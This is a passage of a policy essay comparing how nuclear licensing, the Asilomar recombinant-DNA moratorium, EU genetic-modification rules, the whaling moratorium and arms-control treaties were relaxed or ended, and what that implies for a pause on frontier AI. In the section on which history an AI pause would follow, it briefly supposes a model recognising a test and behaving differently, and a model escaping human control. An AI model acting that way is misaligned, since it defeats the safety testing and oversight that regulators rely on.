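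Regulation was therefore probably a major cause of the rise, and it did more damage because demand was weak and interest rates were high. Cheap construction was still possible, however. St. Lucie-2 in Florida was under construction when the accident happened, and its builders finished it in six years at $3,100 per kilowatt, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*.

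### Permission that hardly anyone used

The NRC dealt with part of the problem in 1989, when it created a single licence to build and operate a reactor. Companies applied for more than two dozen reactors in the late 2000s, and the NRC eventually licensed 14. Companies started building four of these and finished two, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, which opened in 2023 and 2024. The owners of the other two, at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, abandoned them in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

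Economists had expected the difficulty. Koomey and Hultman (2007), in *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005*, compared forecasts for new reactors with the full cost of electricity from 99 existing ones and warned that some of the forecasts were suspiciously low. Davis (2011), in *Prospects for Nuclear Power*, thought high construction costs had made a revival unlikely even before Fukushima. The estimated cost of Vogtle's expansion rose from an initial $14 billion to $25 billion by 2020. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers on recent plants were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had assumed. American companies had started hardly any reactors in three decades, so few workers on these sites had built one before.

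In 1976, California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Wisconsin, Kentucky, Illinois and West Virginia later adopted similar conditions. These were lift conditions, meaning that the restriction would end once they were met. But no state could meet them itself, and the United States has never opened a permanent repository for waste from power reactors.

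Wisconsin's legislature repealed its ban on new nuclear plants in 2016, and Kentucky's removed its waste disposal requirement in 2017. In 2021 Montana repealed its requirement for a referendum on any new plant, and West Virginia repealed its ban in 2022. Illinois allowed small reactors from 2026 and then large ones. All five legislatures changed the law even though no one had solved the waste problem.

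Ten years after Wisconsin's repeal vote, none of these five states has a new power reactor in operation. The Illinois repeal is too recent for us to learn much from, since even a fast project takes several years. Companies have had enough time to start projects in Wisconsin and Kentucky, but after repeal they still faced federal licensing, construction costs and competition from gas.

### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

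Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024, by 393 votes to 13 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. The act directs the NRC to license reactors in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society. This partly corrects the incentive that the 1975 separation created, because legislators can now hold the NRC to account for what it blocks.

Trump's order of May 2025 went much further:

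- The NRC must decide on a new reactor within 18 months of an application, and on continued operation of an existing one within a year.
- It must set a high bar for demanding design changes once construction has begun.
- It must reconsider ALARA and the assumption that every dose does harm.
- It must revise all its regulations, with final rules due by 23 November 2026.

The penalty for missing a licensing deadline is fairly mild. If the NRC is late, caps limit the hourly fees it can charge the applicant, but the applicant does not get a licence automatically. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Reuters that the agency would take longer if safety required it (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

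The NRC missed the deadline for revising its rules. In March 2026 its *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed 28 sets of changes, three of them complete. The central one, a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, was still a proposal in July (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). In September Nieh expected the work to continue well into 2027.

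The first major change to the reactor rules came in October 2026, 17 months after the order. It lets applicants rely on test data from military and Energy Department reactors (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Another rule is meant to finish most contested hearings in about a year, partly by starting them before NRC staff complete their technical review. Earlier hearings often took several years (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). In November the NRC also confined its independent safety committee to novel or safety-significant questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

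The most disputed proposal would drop ALARA but keep the maximum doses. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, asks whether exposures would rise towards those limits. The NRC replies that the limits are well below the levels associated with health effects. Nieh does not expect major changes at existing large reactors, which suggests that ALARA is not what makes them expensive. He thinks clearer requirements will help companies designing small reactors.

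The NRC's independence is also in dispute. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, concluded that Trump's orders had compromised it, partly because the NRC must now send rule changes to the White House for approval. Nieh rejects this. If the critics are right, the government is loosening the rules by partly undoing the separation of 1975, and an accident at a new reactor could discredit both the plant and the reforms.

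### What companies had built or restarted by late 2026

No reactor licensed under the new rules could have been running by the end of November 2026, because the first major rule was only just taking effect. Under the older rules, the NRC had issued construction permits to Kairos Power for demonstration reactors in Tennessee in 2023 and 2024, and to TerraPower for a commercial reactor in Wyoming in 2026.

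The Palisades plant in Michigan had come closest to a restart. Its owner, Entergy, closed it in May 2022 and transferred it to Holtec for dismantling, but Holtec soon decided to reopen it. By 30 November 2026 workers had loaded all 204 fuel assemblies and closed the reactor, but it was still in cold shutdown, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). They had lost time in September after a fuel assembly tilted during loading. A month earlier the energy secretary had hoped for a restart by the end of November, Arney reported in *U.S. Energy Secretary says Palisades will restart by end of 2026* (2026).

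Palisades had an advantage over the German plants because Holtec had done only limited dismantling before deciding to restart the plant. The project also had federal money. But no government had forced Palisades to close, so a successful restart would show that companies can revive an idle reactor, but not whether they return when a restriction ends.

Technology companies buying power for data centres have helped to pay for the other planned restarts. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy power for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019, and Google made a similar agreement in 2025 for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. Neither reactor was back in service by the end of November. Trump's order lists AI among the industries that need more power, and McDermott links the president's aim of quadrupling nuclear output to the data-centre boom.

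Demand from AI companies came too late to have started the reversal. Wisconsin repealed its ban six years before the release of ChatGPT, and Holtec announced its plans for Palisades in 2022. The AI companies added urgency and customers willing to sign long contracts. Those customers address weak demand, an old cause of the decline that no change to the licensing rules could have fixed.

### How far the analogy with AI holds

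US utilities finished dozens of reactors in the 1980s and one as late as 2016. The popular version of the comparison between nuclear power and AI, which appears in *Pause For Thought*, is therefore wrong to say that the NRC kept Americans safe by preventing anyone from building a reactor between 1975 and 2023. AI Impacts argues more carefully that tightening regulation made new plants uneconomic, and that frontier AI could stall in the same way while the rest of the economy carried on. It adds that the American rules seem to have slowed nuclear research worldwide, because countries that still build reactors use types developed before 1970. But France and South Korea continued to build reactors, so an American licensing system for AI might stop American companies without stopping foreign ones.

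The analogy is strongest for the design of the rules. Like the nuclear regulator, an AI regulator could be required to prevent accidents but not to weigh lost benefits, and could apply a safety standard with no stated end point. Vogtle also suggests that frontier AI developers could lose skills during a long halt.

The comparison is weaker on capital cost. The largest AI data centres cost tens of billions of dollars, as Vogtle did, but unlike a half-finished reactor, they have other uses. Training a model also takes months rather than a decade, so a new rule would more often take effect between projects than during one.

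The number of builders also matters. Dozens of American utilities ordered reactors, often only one or two each, and varied the designs, whereas South Korea had a single utility that built one plant after another. Frontier AI has a handful of developers who train models repeatedly, so they could learn what a regulator wants and spread the cost of compliance over many products. Cheaper computing would offset some of that cost, but reactors became more expensive as the industry grew. A utility that gave up on nuclear power could also sell the same electricity from coal or gas, while an AI company would have no equally good substitute for frontier models.

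Most of these differences suggest that AI would survive costly regulation better than nuclear power did, but AI's shorter product life suggests the opposite. If Palisades runs for the 30 more years that Holtec expects, it will still be operating in 2056, 85 years after it opened. An 18-month review equals 2.5 per cent of the working life of a reactor that lasts 60 years. AI developers often replace their leading models within a year, so many of them would be obsolete before an 18-month review ended.

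## Genetic engineering rules that were relaxed and rules that lasted

American biologists called a halt to some genetic engineering experiments in July 1974. Seven months later, they and their foreign colleagues lifted most of the halt. European governments stopped approving genetically modified crops in 1998. Approvals resumed in 2004, but farmers in the European Union still grow very few of these crops. Both restrictions were precautionary and concerned the same new ability to move genes between species.

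### How biologists ended their own moratorium

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*. The virus causes tumours in hamsters and the bacterium lives in the human gut, so colleagues worried that an escaped strain might spread cancer. Berg put off the experiment. In 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria toxin or antibiotic-resistance genes that they did not naturally carry, and on inserting DNA from animal viruses. The letter had no legal force, but scientists seem to have complied.

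About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with journalists in the room. They agreed to resume most experiments with precautions matched to the estimated risk, and to keep deferring only the most dangerous ones.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of this research, turned the agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Physical containment ranged from P1, an ordinary laboratory where staff followed careful practices, to P4, a sealed facility of the kind used for the deadliest germs. Biological containment ranged from EK1 to EK3 and relied on weakened bacteria. At EK2, the chance of the inserted DNA surviving outside the laboratory had to be below about one in 100 million. Researchers could trade one kind of protection for the other. To work with random pieces of primate DNA, for example, they needed either a P4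 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria. The guidelines banned six classes of experiment, including releasing modified organisms into the environment.

Specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could not easily become an epidemic pathogen because it survived poorly in the gut. NIH scientists then tested a risk close to the one Berg had first feared. They put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria in a P4 laboratory and gave the bacteria to mice. The live bacteria did not infect the mice, though some of the recombinant DNA did when the scientists extracted and injected it.

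The NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages. From January 1979 it exempted roughly a third of experiments and lowered the containment level for most others. In 1980 it moved most work with K-12 to the lowest level, and in 1982 it replaced the remaining outright bans with case-by-case review. At about the same time, patients became able to buy human insulin made by modified bacteria. The NIH never fully repealed the guidelines, but they no longer stopped much research.

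The moratorium ended quickly because the people who had imposed it wanted to get back to work and could lift it without asking a legislature. The containment levels also helped, because the NIH could move an experiment that looked safer than expected from P3 to P2 without declaring the whole field safe.

The scientists had an obvious interest in the outcome. They kept biological weapons and human genetic modification off the agenda at Asilomar, and outsiders had little say. The government responded to criticism of their control in 1978 by adding more public members to the committee that advised the NIH. Nobody has since traced an epidemic to the research, which suggests that the scientists judged the risk correctly, but a self-interested group could have made the same decision even if the danger had been real.

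Public involvement did not prevent restrictions from ending either. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to stop the higher-risk work for three months, then extended the halt by another three. The council also appointed a board of local residents, which heard months of evidence and recommended letting the research go ahead with some extra safeguards. The council agreed in February 1977. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject and passed none.

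Scientists found it much harder to take modified organisms outside. In 1983 the NIH approved a field test of bacteria that two Californian researchers had altered to protect crops from frost. Campaigners sued, a federal judge blocked the test in 1984, and the researchers did not spray the bacteria until 1987. The NIH could relax its own rules for laboratories, but courts, other agencies and worried neighbours also had a say in field tests.

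### Europe's halt on modified crops

The European Community passed its first directive on releasing genetically modified organisms in 1990. By 1998 it had approved only a handful of crops, including MON810, an insecticide-producing maize from the American company Monsanto. Trust in food regulators was low because the British government had admitted in 1996 that mad cow disease had probably infected people.

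Governments then stopped approving new products after October 1998, although no law required them to. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. The EU met this condition for lifting the halt. A directive of March 2001 required a fuller assessment of environmental risk, monitoring after release, and renewal of each consent after at most ten years. Two regulations in 2003 added tracing and required a label on food with modified ingredients. They exempted only traces that the producer could not have avoided and that made up no more than 0.9 per cent of an ingredient. In May 2004 the European Commission approved a modified sweetcorn for import, which ended the halt after five years and seven months.

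But meeting the condition did not change how governments voted. Approval required a qualified majority, which counts both countries and population, and governments hardly ever reached one for or against a modified crop. The decision then fell to the Commission, which usually approved imports but hesitated over cultivation. The seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 to sell another insect-resistant maize for planting. The EU's food safety authority gave a favourable opinion, and in 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. The next year 19 of the 28 governments opposed the maize, but under the weighted voting rules that was too few to reject it. The Commission had still not approved it in 2015.

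The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization. Its panel ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had caused undue delay and that nine national bans in six countries were not based on proper risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval for them. The general moratorium had already ended by then, so the ruling did little to get modified seed planted.

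Approval also did not guarantee that anyone would plant a crop. BASF, a German chemical company, waited more than 13 years for permission to grow a potato with starch modified for industrial use, which the European Commission granted in 2010. In 2012 BASF gave up selling the potato in Europe and announced that it would move its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States. A court annulled the approval in 2013.

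In 2015 the EU let each government ban the cultivation of genetically modified crops on its territory for reasons other than safety, such as land use or farm policy. Seventeen countries opted out completely, and so did regions of Belgium and the United Kingdom. MON810 is the only modified crop still grown commercially in the EU, nearly all of it in Spain and Portugal. EU farmers have recently planted about 100,000 hectares or less of it a year, compared with more than 70 million hectares of modified crops in the United States.

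*Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, from GMWatch, which campaigns against these crops, attributes the low figure to opposition from consumers and the market. That is partly right, since many supermarkets promised to keep modified ingredients out of their own products. But French farmers planted about 22,000 hectares of MON810 in 2007 and stopped because the government banned it the following year.

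Europe kept importing modified animal feed throughout. It buys roughly 30 million tonnes of soya beans and meal in a typical year, mostly from countries where farmers grow modified varieties, and shops do not have to label the resulting meat, milk or eggs. This probably helped the restriction last. Livestock farmers would have fought hard against a ban that cut off their feed, but they had little reason to campaign for the right to plant modified maize. The restriction also became easier to defend because most voters never noticed a drawback.

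### The exception for new techniques

The 2026 reform concerns new genomic techniques (NGTs), which change a plant's DNA at a chosen place and barely existed when the EU wrote its directive. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2024) describes the best known, CRISPR, as molecular scissors that Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna introduced in 2012. Breeders can alter the plant's own DNA (targeted mutagenesis) or insert DNA from a plant it could be crossed with (cisgenesis). Older modified crops are usually transgenic, which means they contain genes from species they could never breed with.

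The 2001 directive exempted plants that breeders had altered with radiation or chemicals, because those methods had a long safety record. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover mutagenesis techniques developed mostly since the directive. A breeder could therefore use radiation to cause many random mutations in seeds and sell the result without a special licence, but needed one to make a single planned change. Getting a licence could take over 10 years and cost up to €10 million, according to Food Online's *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* (2026).

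National governments asked the Commission for a study in 2019. The study, published in 2021, found the old law unsuitable for these plants, partly because laboratories sometimes cannot tell an edited plant from a natural mutant. The Commission proposed a new law in July 2023, and Parliament and the national governments reached a provisional agreement in December 2025 (The Brussels Times, *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*, 2026). They adopted the law in June 2026. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, edited plants remain under the old rules, and the Commission still has to write the technical requirements for breeders.

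The text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), divides NGT plants into two categories. A category 1 plant must meet limits that are supposed to reflect what conventional breeding can do:

- In targeted mutagenesis, each inserted or substituted stretch of DNA may be at most 20 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) long. Deletions can be any length.
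- A breeder may make no more than three such changes in any sequence that codes for a protein, not counting changes in its non-coding parts.
- In cisgenesis, inserted DNA must come from the gene pool available to conventional breeders and generally must not interrupt one of the plant's own genes.
- The total may not exceed 20 changes for each copy of the genome, so bread wheat, which has six copies, could have up to 120.

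Once officials verify that a plant meets these limits, the rules for modified organisms no longer apply to it. Its breeder does not need the risk assessment or authorisation that those rules require, and food made from it does not need a label. The plant must still appear in a public database, and its seed must have a label so that farmers know what they are buying.

Everything else stays restricted. Category 2 plants still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labels, although regulators may ask for less data in some cases. Governments may still ban their cultivation. Any NGT plant designed to tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide goes into category 2, however small the edit. Transgenic crops, modified animals and modified microorganisms remain under the old law. Even GMWatch's *Review 606*, which is hostile to the reform, notes that the industry has not managed to roll back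 restrictions on existing modified crops.

The law also creates a new restriction that could last a long time, by keeping NGT plants out of organic farming. Its preamble says the ban on category 1 plants should last until "further consideration takes place", but the law sets no end date. The Commission must evaluate the ban's effects between five and ten years after the first decision under the new rules. If that decision comes soon after the law applies in July 2028, the evaluation will arrive between 2033 and 2038. The Commission will then propose a change only if it thinks one is appropriate.

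### How long the relaxation took

The answer depends on which restriction one counts from.

| Starting point | Years until adoption in June 2026 | Years until the law applies in July 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| First directive on modified organisms, April 1990 | 36.2 | 38.2 |
| Start of the halt in approvals, October 1998 | 27.7 | 29.8 |
| Current directive, March 2001 | 25.3 | 27.3 |
| Court ruling on newer techniques, July 2018 | 7.9 | 10.0 |

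The last row is the fairest measure for edited plants, because nobody could have bred one with CRISPR in 1998 and their legal status was unclear before 2018. People who want to grow transgenic crops are still waiting for the rules to be relaxed. By comparison, the NIH relaxed its guidelines four and a half years after Berg's letter.

### The case for keeping the European rules

The reform passed narrowly. Croatia, Hungary, Austria, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia voted against it in April 2026, while Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Minutes* (2026). The remaining 18 countries have 66.59 per cent of the EU's population, as reported by Inf'OGM, a French watchdog critical of modified crops. Passage required at least 65 per cent, so the law would have failed if any one supporting country with more than about 7 million people had abstained.

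The opponents' most persuasive argument is that shoppers will lose a choice. Under the old rules, a shopper who objects to genetic modification can read the label and buy something else. Shoppers will no longer be able to do this for category 1 foods, which Slovakia gave as its main reason for voting no. The loss could be large. *Szakmai szervezetek jogi fellépést sürgetnek az új uniós génkezelési technikákkal szemben* (Ancsy, 2026) reports that Greenpeace Hungary and two other groups cite an analysis that 94 per cent of classifiable NGT plants could qualify for category 1. People may want a label for religious or ethical reasons, or because they dislike the companies involved, and proof that the food is safe would not address those reasons.

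But labels could protect this choice without a planting ban. The counterargument is that pollen and seed spread, so one farmer's decision can cost an organic neighbour money. Austria welcomed the ban in organic farming but asked how farmers could comply at reasonable cost if animal feed from category 1 plants carried no label.

Hungary objected that the categories depend on the number and size of a breeder's edits and ignore their effects on the plant. The law's defenders reply that conventional breeding can produce the same changes without anyone demanding a special assessment. But the law partly reflects Hungary's point, because it excludes herbicide tolerance on the ground that careless use can breed resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique". Austria also feared that patents on edited plants would drive small breeders out of business. The law addresses this mainly through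 disclosure, a voluntary code of conduct and a commitment to study the effects.

A lasting restriction may also have democratic consent. Croatia wanted each country to decide whether to allow NGT plants, as countries have been able to do for other modified crops since 2015, and the Cypriot and Hungarian parliaments had formally objected that the proposal took too much power from national governments, according to the European Parliament's *Resolution of 17 June 2026 on the Council position at first reading* (2026). Under the 2015 system, Spain could grow modified maize while Austria refused it, and elected governments kept those policies through several elections. If people understand a restriction and still want it, its survival is not a failure of democracy, even if most scientists think the risk is small. The strongest reply is that such restrictions also harm people who had no vote. Critics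 blame European resistance for slowing crops intended for poorer countries, such as Golden Rice, which is engineered to supply vitamin A.

Some defenders also have money at stake. ARGE Gentechnik-frei (2026), which represents Austrian producers of food sold as free of genetic engineering, wants Austria to support a legal challenge to the law. Its members' label is valuable partly because the old rules made modified ingredients traceable. This makes them similar to Yandle's bootleggers, though many probably believe in the cause too.

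Slovakia has challenged the law at the EU's Court of Justice. Týden's *Fico* (2026) quotes its prime minister, Robert Fico, as saying that he feared for people's health and that the reform was just about business. A group led by German organic plant breeders has filed a separate case at the EU's General Court, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. Neither case automatically suspends the law, but a company deciding whether to develop a plant for the European market now has to allow for the chance that judges will annul the law.

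### Which history would an AI pause follow?

The two histories differ first in who had to agree to a change. One agency could relax the American guidelines, whereas changing the European rules required the Commission, Parliament and a qualified majority of governments. For frontier AI, a temporary halt that laboratories imposed on themselves or a limit that one agency could raise would be closer to Asilomar, while a treaty or a ban that ends only with strong public support would be closer to the European case.

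Evidence of safety also had more effect in the United States than in Europe. American officials could use a reassuring experiment to lower a containment level. In Europe, favourable opinions from the food safety authority rarely produced a majority, because many objections concerned choice, patents and the kind of farming people wanted. Opposition to AI is similarly mixed. Someone who fears that a model will escape human control might accept good evidence that it cannot, but someone who objects to losing a job or to the power of a few companies has no reason to change position when a model passes a safety test. A pause that both groups supported could outlast the safety concerns.

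Even for those concerns, AI is harder to test than K-12, because researchers could measure how long the bacterium survived in a gut, and it could not recognise an experiment and behave differently. An AI regulator could still copy the containment levels, for example by letting a developer run a new model only on isolated computers at first, then release it to selected users, and then more widely. Officials would need a test for each step that they trusted enough to act on.

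The biologists who wanted to resume their research were also the experts whom officials consulted. AI developers have an even stronger motive to resume, but they have far more money at stake than Berg's colleagues did in 1975, so the public may be less willing to let them decide when the danger has passed. Officials could follow the example of the Cambridge board and give people with no stake in the research a specific question, access to experts and a deadline.

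A country's rules on imports could matter as much as its rules on development. If it banned the training of frontier models but let its companies use foreign ones, those companies would be in much the same position as European livestock farmers. They would still get most of the benefit, so few of them would campaign to lift the ban, and the country could lose its own developers without most voters noticing. If it banned foreign models too, the pressure to lift the ban would be much stronger.

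European legislators eventually made an exception for newer techniques but kept the rule for transgenic crops. This was politically easier than admitting the original restriction was a mistake, and some governments did not think it was one. Legislators who wanted to loosen an AI ban might do the same by exempting models for medicine or a new training method that seemed safer. Patients could then get much of the benefit while general-purpose frontier models stayed banned.

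## How international moratoria and arms control treaties end

An international restriction can be easy for one government to leave but very hard for the members to repeal together. This has been true of the moratorium on commercial whaling for 40 years.

### What governments write into treaties

Most treaties have an end date or a way out. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) describes a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, more than half of which had a fixed term. *(Re)discovering the continent*, a chapter of Koremenos's book on the same sample, reports fixed terms in over 80 per cent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found that 70 per cent of the agreements let members withdraw and 19 per cent had an escape clause, which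 lets a member stop complying for a while without leaving. Only 13 of the agreements had none of these features.

Koremenos argues that a fixed term can make a government's promise more believable. A government that cannot predict how a treaty will work can credibly promise to keep it for five years, but not for ever. Her example is the 1962 coffee agreement, which divided exports among producing countries. Brazil wanted to protect its large share while African producers expected to grow, so they agreed to a limited term and bargained again when it ended. By 1983 Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent.

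A treaty with a fixed term does not always expire. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

Some governments join a treaty with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes part of the treaty for them. When the agreements in the sample took effect, 32 per cent of those on human rights had reservations, but only 1 per cent of those on economics did.

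States regularly withdraw from treaties, but far less often than they join them. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Since 1975, withdrawals had averaged about one every ten days. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945 had ever lost a member this way. Some withdrawals may have been replacements, because a state that ratifies a newer treaty sometimes leaves the older one automatically.

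If a treaty has no exit clause, international law presumes that members may not leave, but some have left anyway. Indonesia quit the United Nations in 1965, returned within a few years, and accepted the official view that it had only paused its participation.

Arms control treaties often require a departing state to give its reasons. Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, a state could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The state judged this for itself, so the clause made leaving more embarrassing but not much harder. Helfer describes a trade-off for drafters. Easy exit attracts more members and lets them make bigger promises, but members will put less effort into complying if they expect their partners to leave.

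### The whaling moratorium and its promised review

The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits in a document called the Schedule. The *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (Centre for International Law, 1946), an unofficial text of the founding treaty, requires three quarters of the votes cast to change the Schedule. A change does not bind a government that objects within a set period, initially 90 days.

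In 1982 the members of the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. The proposal needed 24 votes to pass. Scientists were unsure how many whales were left, and governments disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all.

The International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946* (2018), an edition of the Schedule, commits members to assess the whaling ban's effects on whale stocks "by 1990 at the latest" and to consider other catch limits. Members had to consider a change but did not have to make one, and the zero limits would continue if they did nothing. A ban can also be left without a review date. Members were due to review a separate ban on whaling in the Indian Ocean in 2002. They agreed to continue it but did not discuss whether to set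 another date.

At the governments' request, scientists spent more than eight years developing a method for setting safe catch limits, according to the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'*. The method combines past catches with surveys of whale numbers, and gives a lower limit when the surveys are uncertain. If a stock is below 54 per cent of its original size, the limit is zero. The Commission approved the method in 1994 but did not write it into the Schedule, according to the *2013 International Whaling Commission fact sheet*.

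Governments wanted an inspection scheme first. They had good reason, because Russian scientists had recently revealed that Soviet fleets had killed about 180,000 more whales than they reported. But negotiators then spent twelve years on how many foreign observers to put on ships, how to trace whale meat by its DNA, whether to collect data on animal suffering, and who would pay.

In 2004 the chairman of the International Whaling Commission proposed a package that would have ended the moratorium on a set date and confined whaling to national waters for perhaps the first five years. Very few stocks would have had a catch limit above zero. Some governments still objected to linking the inspection scheme to the end of the moratorium. In 2005 a proposal from Japan got 23 votes to 29, short of the 39 it needed for a three-quarters majority. The next year the working group reported that the talks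 were at an impasse.

At the same meeting in 2006, members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal effect, because lifting the moratorium would have taken a three-quarters majority, or 49 votes. The moratorium's 32 supporters could not have imposed it that year either, so it survived because it had no end date. If it had expired every ten years unless three quarters voted to renew it, the same votes would have ended it, although some governments might have voted differently with more at stake.

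The most recent attempt to revive commercial whaling failed without a vote. Antigua and Barbuda asked the Commission's meeting in Hobart, which ended in October 2026, to discuss the "sustainable use" of whales. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reports that Grenada withdrew the proposal on the last day. The Commission has 89 members, so if all of them voted, 23 could keep the moratorium in place.

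It is debatable whether the whaling moratorium has outlasted its reason. Scientists now have a method for calculating catch limits, which solves the scientific problem that helped to justify the moratorium, at least for the more plentiful stocks. But many governments believe that killing whales is cruel or that whalers will cheat, and the method addresses neither belief. Whaling countries complain that other countries changed the conditions after the scientists had met them. Their opponents can reply that the 1982 decision included no promise to allow whaling again.

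An AI treaty could face the same difficulty as the whaling moratorium, where scientists finished their work but governments did not agree on how to check compliance. Researchers would have to show that a model was safe, and governments would have to agree on how to check that other countries were training only permitted models.

### How Norway, Iceland and Japan kept whaling

Norway objected to the moratorium on commercial whaling before the deadline, so it does not apply to Norwegian whalers. They resumed commercial hunting in 1993 under limits their government sets.

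Iceland had not objected to the moratorium on commercial whaling. It left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and tried to return in 2001 with a reservation to the moratorium. According to the Commission's *2001 Annual Meeting* (2001), the members voted not to accept the reservation and let Iceland attend only as an observer. Sixteen members boycotted the vote as illegal. Iceland rejoined in 2002 with a new reservation, in which it promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while talks on the inspection scheme were making progress. The talks stalled in 2006, and Iceland resumed commercial whaling that October. Eighteen governments objected to the reservation, and the Dutch Treaty Database records that Mexico refused to treat Iceland as a member.

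Japan also objected at first, but dropped the objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It then relied on an article of the treaty that lets any government permit whaling for scientific research, and the meat was sold. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as research. The Commission rejected a last Japanese proposal in September 2018, and in December Japan gave notice that it would leave. It left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day.

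The Environmental Investigation Agency's campaign report *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) puts the number of whales killed since 1986 at more than 44,000. Whalers killed more than that in a single year in the early 1960s, so the moratorium has worked fairly well despite these exceptions.

The exceptions probably helped the whaling moratorium last. Norway has less reason to fight a ban that does not bind it, and the whaling side lost a vote when Japan left the International Whaling Commission. The same could happen with an AI ban. The countries most eager to resume training would leave first, and the remaining members would be more cautious on average and less likely to lift the ban. It could then last for decades among its members while the most dangerous work continued elsewhere.

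A country that can resume whaling may also decide to stop. In September 2026, Iceland's government announced a bill to ban commercial whaling permanently, which would leave Norway and Japan as the only countries that allow it, according to All Things Nordic's *Iceland Moves to End Commercial Whaling* (2026). The bill is due in parliament in February 2027. An earlier government had issued whaling licences for 2025 to 2029 (Williams, *Iceland towards ban on whaling*, 2026).

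### Nuclear tests and the arms control treaties

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, without a treaty, while they negotiated a permanent ban. The United States had offered to stop for a year and later extended this to the end of 1959. It then declared itself free to resume but did not. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union started testing again. It set off more than 50 devices in just over two months, including the largest bomb ever exploded.

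After the Soviet Union broke the nuclear testing moratorium in September 1961, the United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but was not ready for a major series of atmospheric tests until the following April. When a halt breaks down, a country that has quietly prepared can gain a lead over one that has not. An AI pause would have the same problem, since engineers could design a large training run in secret and start it the day the pause collapsed.

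The 1958 halt to nuclear testing collapsed in 1961. A treaty in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but it was a new agreement and narrower than the halt, because it allowed underground tests. Because of this treaty, writers on AI pauses sometimes mistakenly count the 1958 halt among those that became permanent.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had no end date. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. A member could leave with six months' notice. The United States gave notice in February 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. The treaty ended that August, and 16 days later the Americans tested a ground-launched missile that it would have prohibited. They could do this quickly because they already had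 a suitable ship-launched missile, a type the treaty had never covered.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years, with the option of a single extension of up to five years. In 2021 the two presidents extended it by the full five years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did too, but the two governments reached no formal agreement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Donald Trump called for a new and better treaty. Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

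The treaty expired at the end of its fixed term, when relations between the parties were too poor for them to negotiate a replacement, although nobody had decided that the limits were unnecessary. A sunset clause in an AI treaty could likewise remove a restriction while the danger remained.

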